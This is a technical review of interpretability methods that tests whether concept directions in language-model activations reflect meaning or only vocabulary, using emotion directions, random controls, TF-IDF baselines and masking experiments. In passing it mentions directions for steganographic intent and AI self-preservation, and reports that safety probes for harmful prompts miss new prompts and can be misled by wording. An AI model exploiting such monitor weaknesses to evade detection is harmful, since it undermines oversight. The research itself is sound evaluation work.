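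Related directions also share whole passages. The top-20 lists for sixteen fear directions contain 320 entries but only 72 distinct peaks. "Frightened" and "scared" share 19 of their 20 top passages, as do "on edge" and "unnerved". Many of the shared peaks are words for bodily reactions, and Hollowell compares the family to "a single racing-heart detector". A reader could reasonably name all sixteen "fear", but the lists give little basis for naming one "on edge" and another "unnerved".

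Hollowell also checked whether the directions simply find the emotion's name. Only 148 of the 3,420 top documents contain the name as a whole word, and the peak falls on the name in 9 of those (6.1%). This is strong evidence against simple name-matching, which would mostly have retrieved documents containing the name and peaked there. The name still has some effect. If it occurs once in a document of 1,150 tokens, the average length of the top documents, a randomly chosen token would hit it about 0.09% of the time. The observed rate is about 70 times as high.

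However, a direction that misses the name may still follow wording rather than meaning. Because the stories avoided the name, the directions may rely on other words, such as "pounding" or "trembling". The peaks that the fear directions share fit this explanation, as does Hollowell's finding that much of the emotion geometry is already present in the model's fixed embeddings. A "scared" direction also misses the name if it peaks on "frightened", or just before "scared", where the model may be about to predict that word.

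Hollowell concludes that the directions reliably find emotional passages, but that the peak token is often not where the emotion appears. This fits Goldberg and colleagues' finding that the highest token score is good for detecting whether a text contains a concept. The peak may fall on a later comma or name because attention can carry information there from the emotional passage. Hollowell cites earlier work that found summaries of sentiment at such tokens. The peaks could also be accidents of the corpus. Hollowell proposes removing the emotion directions only at these tokens to see whether the model's output changes.

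The evidence that the passages fit the emotions is weaker than the evidence about the peaks. Hollowell gives no count of the passages that fit and did not have anyone label the passages blind. For twelve of the emotions, Hollowell prints passages selected as suitable for printing. Most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" contained no relevant emotion, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked near the top for both.

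Two numerical checks support the directions, but neither establishes what they track. Each direction scores its own stories higher than ordinary text. The gap is at least 1.01 standard deviations, with a median of 2.08. A gap is unsurprising because the directions came from those stories, and Hollowell treats it as a check of scale, not meaning. Hollowell reports that Sofroniew and colleagues used a similar check on a different probe, meant to detect a character's lasting emotional state. They concluded that the probe had overfitted because it scored very low on natural documents and its top passages had little emotional content.

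The other check compares the cosine between each pair of directions with the correlation between their scores across 831,703 tokens. The two measures correlate at 0.907 over all 14,535 pairs. Much of this agreement could follow from the arithmetic, because if activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two directions' scores would equal their cosine, whatever the texts were about.

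### Asking whether a surface rule is enough

Automatic labelling needs random controls as much as human reading does. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on models with random weights. In many settings, labels for the resulting features scored about as well as those for features from trained models. One plausible reason is that an untrained model still gives every token its own vector, so a feature can respond to one word and receive an accurate label.

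In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) used trained language models but restricted the autoencoders' feature directions or activation patterns to random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A good interpretability score therefore shows that the top-ranked texts share something recognisable, which may be just a word.

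Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, made this distinction part of the labelling itself. They sampled 1,000 features at random from each of several sparse autoencoders for Qwen3.5-9B. For each feature, a language model read ten strongly activating texts from different documents, without knowing the type of autoencoder, the feature's number or the activation values. It then assigned one of three levels:

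| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | No reusable rule covers at least six of the ten texts |
| 1 | One surface rule alone explains at least eight |
| 2 | One coherent concept or function is the best explanation for at least six |

Surface rules include exact words, fixed phrases, names, boilerplate, punctuation and local syntax. The judge had to state separately whether a single surface rule would be sufficient. A feature passed only if it reached level 2, at least six texts matched, and no single surface rule was sufficient.

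A standard autoencoder encodes each token separately, and 17.2% of its features passed. The share rose to 34.8% for an autoencoder that encodes the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Averaging thus doubled the share of features that looked conceptual, but about two-thirds still failed.

Passing the rubric does not establish that a feature follows meaning. If the same seven of ten texts contain "sorry" and are about apologies, the word falls short of the eight texts needed for level 1, but the concept exceeds the six needed for level 2. Related words such as "afraid", "scared" and "terrified" can also explain a list without counting as one surface rule. And the judge reads only texts that activate the feature strongly, so it cannot check whether "sorry" appears just as often in texts that don't.

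Wang and colleagues tested some features further with passages about backtracking, or giving up one plan for another. When they rewrote the passages without cue words such as "wait", a feature from the chunk autoencoder still detected 66% of them, while the token-level features detected under 5%. The rewriting also removed the words that had activated the token-level features, which made the test harder for those features.

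### A procedure for reading

These results suggest the following way to read a ranking:

1. Rank texts from two different kinds of corpus. Draw a second sample from each corpus to see how much the lists change by chance.
2. Rank the same texts on several random directions. A stricter control is a direction made from the original contrasting texts after shuffling their pole labels, because it is more likely to lie where activations vary a lot.
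3. Take texts from the whole range of scores, with no more than one from each document. For a direction with two poles, include the middle and the negative end.
4. Mix the lists from all the directions and hide the scores, the corpus and the intended concept. Let at least two readers label each list, without marking the peak tokens.
5. Ask the readers what the texts share, which texts fit the description, and whether a surface rule alone would explain the list. Have them write down the best surface rule they can find, even if they prefer a conceptual label.
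6. Test the label on texts that played no part in choosing it.

Step 3 can follow *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which takes up to ten top examples of each feature and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. It uses different articles to write and test the feature descriptions, and each of two language models tests the descriptions that the other wrote. Some of the test texts are deliberately difficult because they activate a similar feature but not the one being described. For a fear direction, the equivalent would be texts that score high on anger or surprise but not on fear.

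The comparison with random directions should be based on the content of the labels, not on whether readers find a pattern. A useful measure is how often blinded readers choose the intended concept from a list of ten descriptions. A reader who guesses at random has a 10% chance of being right on one corpus and, if the guesses are independent, a 1% chance of being right on two.

Step 6 can show that a label is too broad even when it fits every text on the list. In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature labels, described a feature as instructions for web development. Texts written to match that description did not activate the feature. Texts written from a narrower description, which named the programming language Dart and some of its components, activated it more strongly than the best example on Neuronpedia.

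## Testing the direction against words alone

A person reading ten top-ranked texts can notice that seven contain "sorry", but can't add up the evidence from thousands of words that each make one pole slightly more likely. A simple classifier can do this using only word counts, so any claim that a direction follows meaning needs a comparison with one. If the classifier produces about the same ranking, the ranking is no evidence that the direction captures anything beyond vocabulary.

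### A direction made of word counts

The usual word-only method is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It turns a text into a list with one number for each word in the vocabulary. As *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains, this number is how often the word occurs in the text, lowered if the word occurs in most texts and raised if it is rare. A common formula is

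entry for word w = (count of w in the text) × ln(N / n(w))

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n(w) is the number that contain w. Researchers can compute a difference in means from these lists just as they would from activations. Take two invented texts about admitting an error, "Sorry, I broke the vase" and "Sorry, I lost the key", and two about hiding one, "The cat broke the vase" and "Nobody lost the key":

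| Word | Texts containing it | ln(N / n) | Admitting average | Hiding average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorry, I | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| broke, vase, lost, key | 2 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| cat, nobody | 1 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| the | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The words for the shared situation cancel, leaving the words that occur at only one pole. A new text's score is the dot product of its list with the last column. "I am sorry for your loss" scores 0.69·0.69 for "sorry" and the same for "I", for a total of 0.96, although the speaker admits nothing. "The mistake was entirely mine" scores 0, because "the" has no weight and none of the other words occur in the four texts. A direction that tracks meaning should rank the second sentence higher.

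A direction made from activations is partly similar to a TF-IDF direction, since its embedding-layer part also depends only on how often each token occurs at each pole. But related words often have similar embeddings, so an activation direction made from texts containing "sorry" can also respond to "apologies", while TF-IDF treats the two words as unrelated. An activation direction can therefore beat TF-IDF just by matching related words.

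### How well words separate the matched stories

Scherbakov and colleagues built a word-count direction for each of their 1,036 concept pairs from the 200 English stories per pole. They counted single words and pairs of adjacent words that occurred in at least two stories, and scaled each story's vector of counts to length 1. They split the stories into five parts, computed the direction from four and used it to score the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been scored.

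| Words counted | Median AUROC | 5th percentile | Pairs above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.986 | 0.878 | 92% |
| Without 107 function words | 0.984 | 0.866 | 91% |

The function words were articles, prepositions and auxiliary verbs, so the separation doesn't depend on words like "the" and "to". When the researchers shuffled the pole labels, the AUROC fell to 0.48–0.50 in the pairs they tested.

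Some of the distinguishing phrases have little to do with the concept. One pair contrasts steganographic intent, the intent to hide a secret message in innocent-looking text, with benign obfuscation. "This isn't" occurs in 52 of the 200 stories about steganographic intent and in one of the benign stories, which looks like a habit of the models that wrote them. "No hidden" occurs in 33 of the benign stories and in none of the stories about steganographic intent. The benign stories presumably deny that anything is hidden, and a method that counts word pairs can use that denial to tell the two sets apart.

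Activation directions made from 128 stories per pole had a median AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997 on new stories. Those stories were in five languages, so the comparison with the word-count baseline of 0.986 is inexact. But a direction can barely score higher than that baseline, so the test provides little evidence that directions follow meaning.

On these stories, a direction that followed meaning perfectly and one that followed only words would both score close to 1, so an AUROC of 0.99 is about equally likely under either explanation. High word separability is a property of the stories. It doesn't show that the activation directions track vocabulary, but it does make these stories unsuitable for testing whether the directions track meaning or wording.

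Pairs that word counts separate poorly are more useful for this test. The word-count AUROC was only 0.719 for egoism versus altruism and 0.834 for truthfulness versus lying. Scherbakov and colleagues note that the hardest 5% of pairs tend to be distinctions of value or alignment, where the two poles use similar words in different senses. A story about someone who donates to help others and one about someone who donates to be admired could share most of their vocabulary. If an activation direction scored 0.99 on such a pair, word counts could not explain the result. A median over 1,036 pairs barely reflects the fifty or so hardest, so researchers should report those separately.

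Word counts also fail on a language missing from the training stories. A word-count direction made from English, German, Spanish and Russian stories would have almost no words in common with a Mandarin story. Scherbakov and colleagues made activation directions from four languages and used them to classify stories in the fifth, with a median AUROC of 0.997 to 0.999. This is good evidence that the activation directions don't depend on particular strings of letters. They could still depend on apologetic vocabulary, though, if the model represents "sorry" and its Mandarin equivalent similarly.

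### Vocabulary and how fast a direction settles

Directions stabilize more slowly when the two poles' stories use similar words. Scherbakov and colleagues found this when they tried to predict each direction's stability, meaning the average cosine between versions of the direction made from separate sets of stories. Their predictors were five properties of the stories: two measures of how much vocabulary the poles share, how often a story contains its pole's name, the average length, and the ratio of the two poles' lengths.

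The best single predictor was the cosine between the two poles' word frequencies. If one pole uses "sorry" 4 times and "vase" 3 times, and the other uses them 0 and 3 times, this cosine is (4·0 + 3·3) / (5·3) = 0.6. Identical frequencies would give 1. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured stability across all the pairs, where a higher word-frequency cosine predicts lower stability:

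| Predictor | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency cosine alone | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| All five word statistics | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Embedding-layer direction | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The word-frequency cosine also distinguished the 52 slowest pairs from the 52 fastest with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in every model. How often the stories named their pole made no difference. The embedding-layer direction may have done worse because the researchers scaled it to length 1, which discards information about how much the poles' word frequencies differ.

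The correlation has at least two possible explanations. A direction settles quickly when the true difference between the poles is large relative to the variation among stories, and distinctive vocabulary could make up much of that difference. Or pairs with similar vocabulary may differ more subtly in meaning, which would produce a small difference even in a model that represented only meaning. One could test this by writing two sets of stories for the same concept pair, one with the distinctive words and one without, and comparing how fast their directions settle.

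### Removing the most distinctive words

Scherbakov and colleagues tested the role of vocabulary more directly by removing words and making the directions again. They chose ten concept pairs that ranged from hard to easy for word counts. For each pair, they found the 30 words most distinctive of each pole, judged by the number of stories containing them, and replaced every occurrence at either pole with a random generic noun such as "thing", "place" or "matter". As a control, they replaced 60 other words that occurred in at least five stories. They then recomputed the direction in Qwen3-8B from 200 English stories per pole. These are the results at layer 21, and layers 18 and 24 were similar:

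| Concept | Cosine after masking distinctive words | Cosine after masking other words | Word-count AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian push | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Universalism | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Legalism | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI as co-author | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Self-care | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Self-preservation | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Unit and dimensional analysis | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
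| Excessive validation | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Empathy for the vulnerable | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Trust in government | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Eight of the ten directions kept a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original, an angle of at most 20 degrees. "Universalism" fell to 0.91, and "utilitarian push" fell to 0.78, or about 39 degrees. Word separability didn't predict which directions would change most. Word counts separate "AI as co-author" perfectly (to two decimals) and barely separate "self-preservation", yet the two directions changed by about the same amount. This is evidence that high word separability in the stories doesn't make a direction lexical.

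Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that for most of the tested pairs, the direction captures the concept "rather than only its characteristic vocabulary". They also report that, in natural text, the direction for admitting an error often peaks near apologies and admissions, and that steering makes a concept's typical words more frequent. The masking results show that most of these directions don't depend on a few dozen keywords, but they could still depend on the thousands of other words left in the stories.

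A direction made entirely of words could also pass this test. Suppose it is a weighted sum of word vectors that all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, with a weight of 3 on each of 60 distinctive words and 1 on each of 6,000 other words. Its squared length is 60·9 + 6,000·1 = 6,540. Masking the distinctive words reduces this to 6,000 if we ignore the fillers, so the cosine with the original is √(6,000 / 6,540) = 0.96. Masking 60 of the other words instead gives 0.995. Both values are typical of the table. Real word lists also contain near-synonyms, so masking "sorry" but leaving "regret" could change the direction even less.

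Masking also leaves many of the model's predictions unchanged. If "I am so sorry" becomes "I am so place", the activation at "so" stays the same, because it depends only on the text up to that point. The model still predicts "sorry" as the next word. So if part of the direction comes from predicting a word, that part can remain even after the word is removed from every story.

A stricter test would continue masking words until the word baseline's AUROC fell to about 0.5. Researchers would have to retrain the baseline after each round, since it can learn to rely on words it had barely used before. If the activations still separated new masked stories, word counts couldn't be the reason. But the baseline starts at an AUROC of 0.986, so this might require masking so many words that the stories no longer make sense.

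Alternatively, researchers could leave the stories intact and score only those that the word-count baseline misclassifies. If the baseline's scores at each pole follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.986 means a cutoff halfway between the poles misclassifies about 6% of stories, or 24 of the 400 English stories for a typical pair. For egoism versus altruism, it misclassifies about 34%, or 136. Researchers would have to check these stories by hand, because they will include some that the generator wrote for the wrong pole.

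### Activation probes against word counts

Studies of linear probes often include a word baseline, and the probe usually outperforms it. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, tested whether activations reveal how demanding a question is. They used Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational tasks into six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. Their 1,128 questions, 188 per level, came from two existing collections. They trained a probe at each layer of four models, using the activation at the question's last token.

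| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% |
| Sentence embeddings | 62% |
| TF-IDF | 73% |
| Activation probe | about 90% |

Sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to summarise a whole sentence, did worse than word counts, so the labels may depend heavily on specific words. Raimondi and Gabbrielli point out that questions at the "remember" level often use verbs like "define" and "list", while "create" questions use "design". They conclude that surface wording explains only part of the probe's accuracy.

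The gap of 17 percentage points could partly reflect how little text the TF-IDF classifier was trained on. Each round of training used about 940 questions averaging 13 words, or roughly 12,000 words in total. The classifier can learn almost nothing about a verb that occurs only once or twice in training, and nothing about one that occurs only in the test questions. The language model learned what these verbs mean from far more text. The probe may therefore do better because the model represents "enumerate" as similar to "list", even if the model does not represent how demanding a question is.

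The probe's success in early layers is another reason for caution. It first reached 90% at layer 2 of Qwen3-4B and layer 4 of two other models, but not until layer 11 of Gemma-3-4B. An abstract judgement of difficulty after two layers would be surprising, but information about word order or question format, which TF-IDF on single words ignores, could well be available by then. If the two collections contain different mixes of levels, a probe could also gain accuracy by recognising which collection a question came from.

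The probe's errors are mixed evidence. Most were between neighbouring levels of the taxonomy, while the word baseline's errors were more scattered. This is consistent with the probe following the taxonomy's order. But the probe also repeatedly confused "apply" with "create", which are not neighbours. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect this is because both levels often use direct instructions, and they accept that regularities in phrasing could still explain part of the result.

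A probe on the model's embeddings helps separate knowledge about individual words from what later layers add. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) includes one in a test on descriptions of ten emotions, where guessing gives 10%:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Embedding-layer probe | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Layer-11 probe | 63.6% |

The model's embeddings were no better than word counts, so the extra nine points must come from the processing between the embeddings and layer 11. The layer-11 probe also reached 58.7% with only 80 training examples per emotion, a quarter of the full set. This is better evidence than a comparison with TF-IDF alone, but the processing could still be combining words into familiar phrases.

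A baseline can also be weak by design. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) compared 46 linguistic measurements with two lists of 46 words each. The measurements did better in 26 of 27 regression settings and all 27 classification settings. The paper warns that this doesn't show that lexical information is unimportant, because the vocabulary was so small. Scherbakov and colleagues' baseline counted every word and adjacent word pair that occurred in at least two stories, so it is much harder to beat.

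Trying several baselines and reporting the best one is safer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* does this for a probe that detects unsafe prompts. It tries four classifiers, based on single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters within words, and prompt length alone. The character classifier did best, so it became the baseline. Unlike single-word counts, character sequences can connect "apology" with "apologise".

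The *PoolBench* (2026) benchmark requires texts for each concept to come from at least three source domains, so that a method can't rely on one domain's vocabulary in place of the concept. For probes that label individual words, *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses a control that assigns each distinct word a random part of speech. A probe that only memorises words would learn these random labels as easily as the real ones.

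Classifiers that use word counts tend to do well when the training and test texts come from the same generator. Wu and colleagues found that one came close to difference in means in their benchmark, with an AUROC gap of 0.009 at one of the four layers tested. They say that the word classifier exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. Changing the source of the test texts can remove this advantage. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained its classifiers on synthetic conversations and tested them on separate datasets, where the best word classifier did much worse than a probe on activations.

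Activation probes can fail the same kind of test. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes for harmful prompts with a classifier that counts words and short phrases. On prompts from the collections used in training, the probes were over 98% accurate and the word classifier was usually over 95% accurate, but that similarity alone couldn't show what the probes had learned. On harmful prompts from two new collections, the probes caught between 0% and 43%. They also flagged 63–92% of prompts that kept the phrasing of harmful ones but replaced the harmful content with something harmless, as in "How to make a bread", and they gave many false alarms on harmless queries containing words that suggest harm. These later results support the view that the probes relied on wording.

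### Comparing the two rankings

For a direction that ranks ordinary text, the comparison with word counts takes four steps:

1. Build a word-count direction from the same contrasting texts as the activation direction. Try several versions and keep the one that best classifies new texts.
2. Rank the same corpus with both directions.
3. Report the rank correlation over the whole corpus and the number of texts that the two top lists share. With 128,000 texts, two random lists of 128 would share about 0.1 texts on average. For an upper reference point, compare activation directions made from two separate halves of the texts.
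4. Read the texts that one direction ranks much higher than the other, without knowing which direction preferred which text.

The small direction from the start of this section illustrates the last two steps. Suppose an activation direction ranks five sentences as follows:

| Sentence | Word-count score | Word-count rank | Activation rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry, I know I broke the vase | 1.44 | 1 | 1 |
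| I am sorry for your loss | 0.96 | 2 | 4 |
| I ate lunch | 0.48 | 3 | 3 |
| The mistake was entirely mine | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Nobody fed the cat | −1.92 | 5 | 5 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6·(2² + 2²) / (5·24) = 0.6. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the activation direction follows meaning, because people who admit mistakes often say "sorry", so a direction that follows meaning should partly agree with word counts. The second and fourth sentences are more informative, because the activation direction ranks the admission without "sorry" above the condolence with it, as it should if it follows meaning. Moving "I ate lunch" to the top instead would have given a higher correlation, 0.7, but would have been evidence against the direction.

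## Finding how much of the score comes from single words at each layer

Besides testing a direction with word counts, researchers can look inside the model and follow the direction's score from layer to layer. At the embedding layer, a token's vector depends only on the token, so "large" has the same vector in "a large lake" and "by and large". A direction can therefore detect only which token is present at this layer, since context affects a token's vector only in later layers, through attention.

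Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a token's dot product with a direction is the sum of contributions from the embedding and each layer. Suppose "sorry" scores 1.0 on a direction for admitting an error, with 0.5 from the embedding, 0.2 from attention, and 0.3 from the MLPs, which process each token separately. The word alone may account for more than 0.5, since an MLP can add the same amount at every "sorry" regardless of context. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the MLPs in the first three layers of Qwen3-8B mostly copy information about the input token.

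A more complete measure uses each token's scores in many different contexts. Here is an invented example for a size direction:

| Token | Scores in two contexts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| enormous | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4 |
| lake | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| full stop | 0.2, −0.2 | 0 |

The variance of the six scores is 0.047, and that of the three averages is 0.027. The token therefore accounts for 57% of the variation, and context accounts for the rest. At the embedding layer, the token's share would be 100%. Real data need many contexts per token, because if a token occurs only once, its score always equals its average. Researchers can avoid this problem by computing the averages on one part of a corpus and testing them on another.

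### Emotion directions without any layers

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* includes emotion directions computed before any layer has run. Hollowell replaced every token in the 205,200 stories with its fixed embedding and computed the 171 directions as before. This calculation ignores word order and context.

To compare layers, Hollowell computed the cosine between every pair of directions at each layer and checked how closely the resulting table matched the one for layer 31, which the main results use. Hollowell also correlated the two main axes of variation with human ratings of valence (pleasantness) and arousal for 45 emotions. The table gives averages over groups of layers:

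| Layers | Match with layer 31 | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 0.882 | 0.479 | 0.179 |
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 0.476 | 0.245 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 0.685 | 0.272 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 0.735 | 0.646 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 0.648 | 0.646 |

The arrangement of the emotions settles in layers 22 to 26. Up to layer 21, it is hardly closer to its later form than it is in the embeddings. The directions for "afraid" and "scared" already have a cosine of 0.96 in the embeddings, compared with 0.99 at layer 31. Two emotions can therefore have similar directions just because their stories use similar words, so a sensible arrangement is weak evidence that the directions track meaning.

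At layer 31 itself, the valence correlation is 0.72. The rise from 0.48 must come from processing after the embedding layer, which could add context or better information about each word. The size of the rise is uncertain because only 45 emotions were rated, and the 95% interval around 0.72 runs from 0.54 to 0.85.

The correlation with arousal rises from 0.18 to 0.67 at layer 31, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to compute arousal itself. That conclusion may be too strong, because these figures use only the second axis of variation. At layer 26, the second axis alone correlated with arousal at 0.41, but the second and third together reached 0.71. The embeddings could also contain information about arousal that the second axis misses.

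The directions begin to promote particular output words at the same layers where the arrangement settles. Hollowell ranked all 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary by how strongly each direction promotes them. The median rank of the emotion's own word went from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23. The stories avoided that word, so its embedding can't explain the change. But a direction from these layers may already partly reflect words that the model could write next.

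### From the current word to the preceding text

Scherbakov and colleagues tracked the scores of 3.3 million tokens from their stories across the layers of Qwen3-8B. They gave each word a polarity based on how closely it aligned with the words typical of either pole. They then correlated each token's score with the polarity of the current word, the preceding words and the later words in the same story.

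The correlation with the current word fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 at the output. The correlation with preceding words levelled off around layer 12 and was 0.44 at layer 22. The correlation with later words rose from about zero to 0.14 at layer 22 and 0.21 at layer 32, which fits the model's gradual shift toward predicting the next word.

The fall to 0.075 suggests that the score largely stops depending on the current word, but polarity is a crude measure of that dependence. Near the first layer, the score should depend mostly on the token itself, yet polarity explains only 13% of its variation (0.36²). At the output, too, the score could depend on the current word more than 0.075 suggests. Measuring how much of the score's variance the token accounts for, as in the size example, would be a better test.

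The correlation with preceding words could still come from combining the scores of single words. If attention averages information from earlier tokens, each token's score becomes a running average of word scores. Suppose "sorry" has a word score of 1 and every other word has 0. At the end of "Sorry for your loss", the average is 0.25, although the speaker admits nothing. Such a score would depend strongly on the preceding words and only slightly on the current one, as scores do in Qwen3-8B's later layers.

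The concept was clearest at punctuation. Scherbakov and colleagues measured this with a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the difference between the poles with the scatter in the scores. At layer 22, the ratio was 2.16 for punctuation, 1.90 for function words and 1.64 for content words. Punctuation had the highest ratio from layer 7 onward, but the order was reversed at the embedding layer. That makes sense because a full stop has the same embedding in both poles' stories, so any later difference there must come from the preceding text. A content word's activation also has to represent the word itself, which probably adds variation unrelated to the concept.

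This may help explain why so many emotion directions peak on punctuation and numerals in ordinary text, but it can't be the only reason, since random directions peaked on such tokens even more often. A clear average difference at punctuation also doesn't mean the highest score in a large corpus will fall there.

With only the first 64 tokens of a story, the scores reached an AUROC of 0.95 at layers 18 to 27. With 128 tokens, they reached 0.95 at every layer from 1 to 36. Since this includes layer 1, where the representation of each word contains little context, high accuracy on longer stories is not evidence that a layer tracks meaning.

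Scherbakov and colleagues also tested whether MLPs respond differently to words and concepts. They nudged an MLP's input along a direction and measured how far its output moved along the same direction. At layer 10, the output counteracted about 19% of the nudge for concept directions and about a third for directions of the poles' typical words. They take this as evidence that concept directions capture more than vocabulary, but the MLP counteracted random directions about as strongly as word directions. It generally counteracted directions more strongly when activations varied less along them, so the result may have little to do with words.

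### Untrained models as a control

Models with random weights provide a baseline for how interpretable a feature can look when it depends only on the words. Heap and colleagues found that automatic labels often scored about as well on these models as on trained ones, but this depended on model size. Randomised versions of the smallest model, Pythia-70M, scored relatively low, while the results for the trained and randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B overlapped.

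In a control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so "sorry" no longer had a consistent vector. The label scores fell close to chance. Good label scores therefore seem to require consistent token vectors but not training.

They also used entropy to measure how many different tokens activate a feature. A feature that responds only to "sorry" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but was generally lower and did not rise in the randomised ones. If a feature's top examples all share one token, an untrained model could plausibly have produced a similar list. A late-layer feature that responds to many tokens is more likely to result from training.

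High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, though. Entropy was also high in the control with random embeddings, and a feature that responds to "sorry", "regret" and "apologise" would have fairly high entropy while still depending on vocabulary. Heap and colleagues also say their results don't show that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models.

In one of the restricted autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested, every feature direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A random starting point is almost at right angles to any given concept direction, so a feature that has a cosine of 0.8 with it can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with the concept (√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6). Their versions with fixed random directions are therefore a stricter control.

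To apply the untrained control to a direction made from contrasting texts, researchers could run those texts through a randomised copy of the model, compute the direction there and rank the same corpus with it. Attention in a newly initialised model usually spreads fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, so this ranking should resemble a running word count. If the trained model's ranking is about the same, it provides no evidence that the direction tracks anything beyond vocabulary.

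### Narrow regions, broad regions and the effect of context

How much a score depends on the current word may also differ between models. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activation spaces of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at about one third and two thirds of each model's depth, into 1,000 to 32,000 regions. Each region has a centre and ten directions of variation around it. A language model then read 25 texts from each of a sample of regions and labelled the region narrow if the texts shared a specific lexical pattern, or broad if they shared a theme.

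One narrow region in Llama centred on the token "National", and the directions within it separated uses of the word, such as sports leagues, political bodies and historic registers. A broad region covered film and television genres. Dividing the space more finely produced more narrow regions in both models. Gemma's regions shifted toward the narrow type, but Llama's stayed mostly broad even with 32,000 regions.

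A context's score is the score of its region's centre plus the score of its offset from that centre. If the centre of the "National" region scores 0.3 on a patriotism direction and the offsets change this by at most 0.1, every "National" scores between 0.2 and 0.4, including those in the names of hockey leagues. In a model with mostly narrow regions, the top-ranked contexts may therefore be more likely to share a token. The labels are imperfect, however, because annotators rarely used the option to answer that the texts had no pattern, and a region with a theme may still consist of texts with related words.

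Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how context changes the activation at a word. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: w.", and into five others, such as "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by w." At 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth, they subtracted each word's activation in the neutral sentence from its activation in each of the others.

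The main axis of variation explained only 7–15% of the variance in these shifts, and Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates. But the shifts also pointed in broadly similar directions. The reported spread corresponds to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees from the average shift, compared with 90 degrees for unrelated directions. The two results are compatible because principal component analysis normally removes the average before measuring variation. Part of the average shift probably comes from the wording of the sentence, which was the same for every word.

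The differences between words also followed patterns. In the four models for which Hu and colleagues report correlations, more concrete words shifted in directions closer to the average, with rank correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and deviation from the average. Words that resemble many other words shifted less, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32. So subtracting one fixed vector for a change of phrasing would not remove the effect of that change from every word's score.

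Hu and colleagues also scrambled the sentences. The relationships between words then matched much less closely across models than they did with the real sentences, and the gap was larger in later layers. Later layers therefore do more than add up the words, although scrambling destroys grammar as well as meaning.

A vector taken from one word can also align with texts that don't contain the word. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) compared vectors for words such as "France" with vectors for phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", separately for each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention). In LLaMA3-8B, the word's vector was more similar to those of phrases for its own class than to those of phrases for other classes in 86–98% of heads, across countries, animals, cartoon characters and emotions. If words and phrases were unrelated,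 we would expect about half.

The phrases don't contain the class name, so matching the name can't explain this, but an association between "Eiffel Tower" and "France" could. Saurez and colleagues also argue that the alignment follows from the architecture. In their proof, any feature that the model reads out linearly has a fixed direction, and the word's own vector must point along it. But the vector that reads a concept can differ from the vector that the concept contributes, as in the earlier "cat" and "happy" example, so the measurements are better evidence for the alignment than the proof, which doesn't establish it.

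### Choosing a layer and a token position

The best layers for concept directions tend to lie between the middle of the model and about three quarters of its depth. In Hollowell's 46-layer model, the arrangement of emotions was most stable at layers 27 to 34. Scherbakov and colleagues found these layers best in their three models:

| Model | Number of layers | Clearest token scores | Strongest concept in steered text |
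|---|---|---|---|
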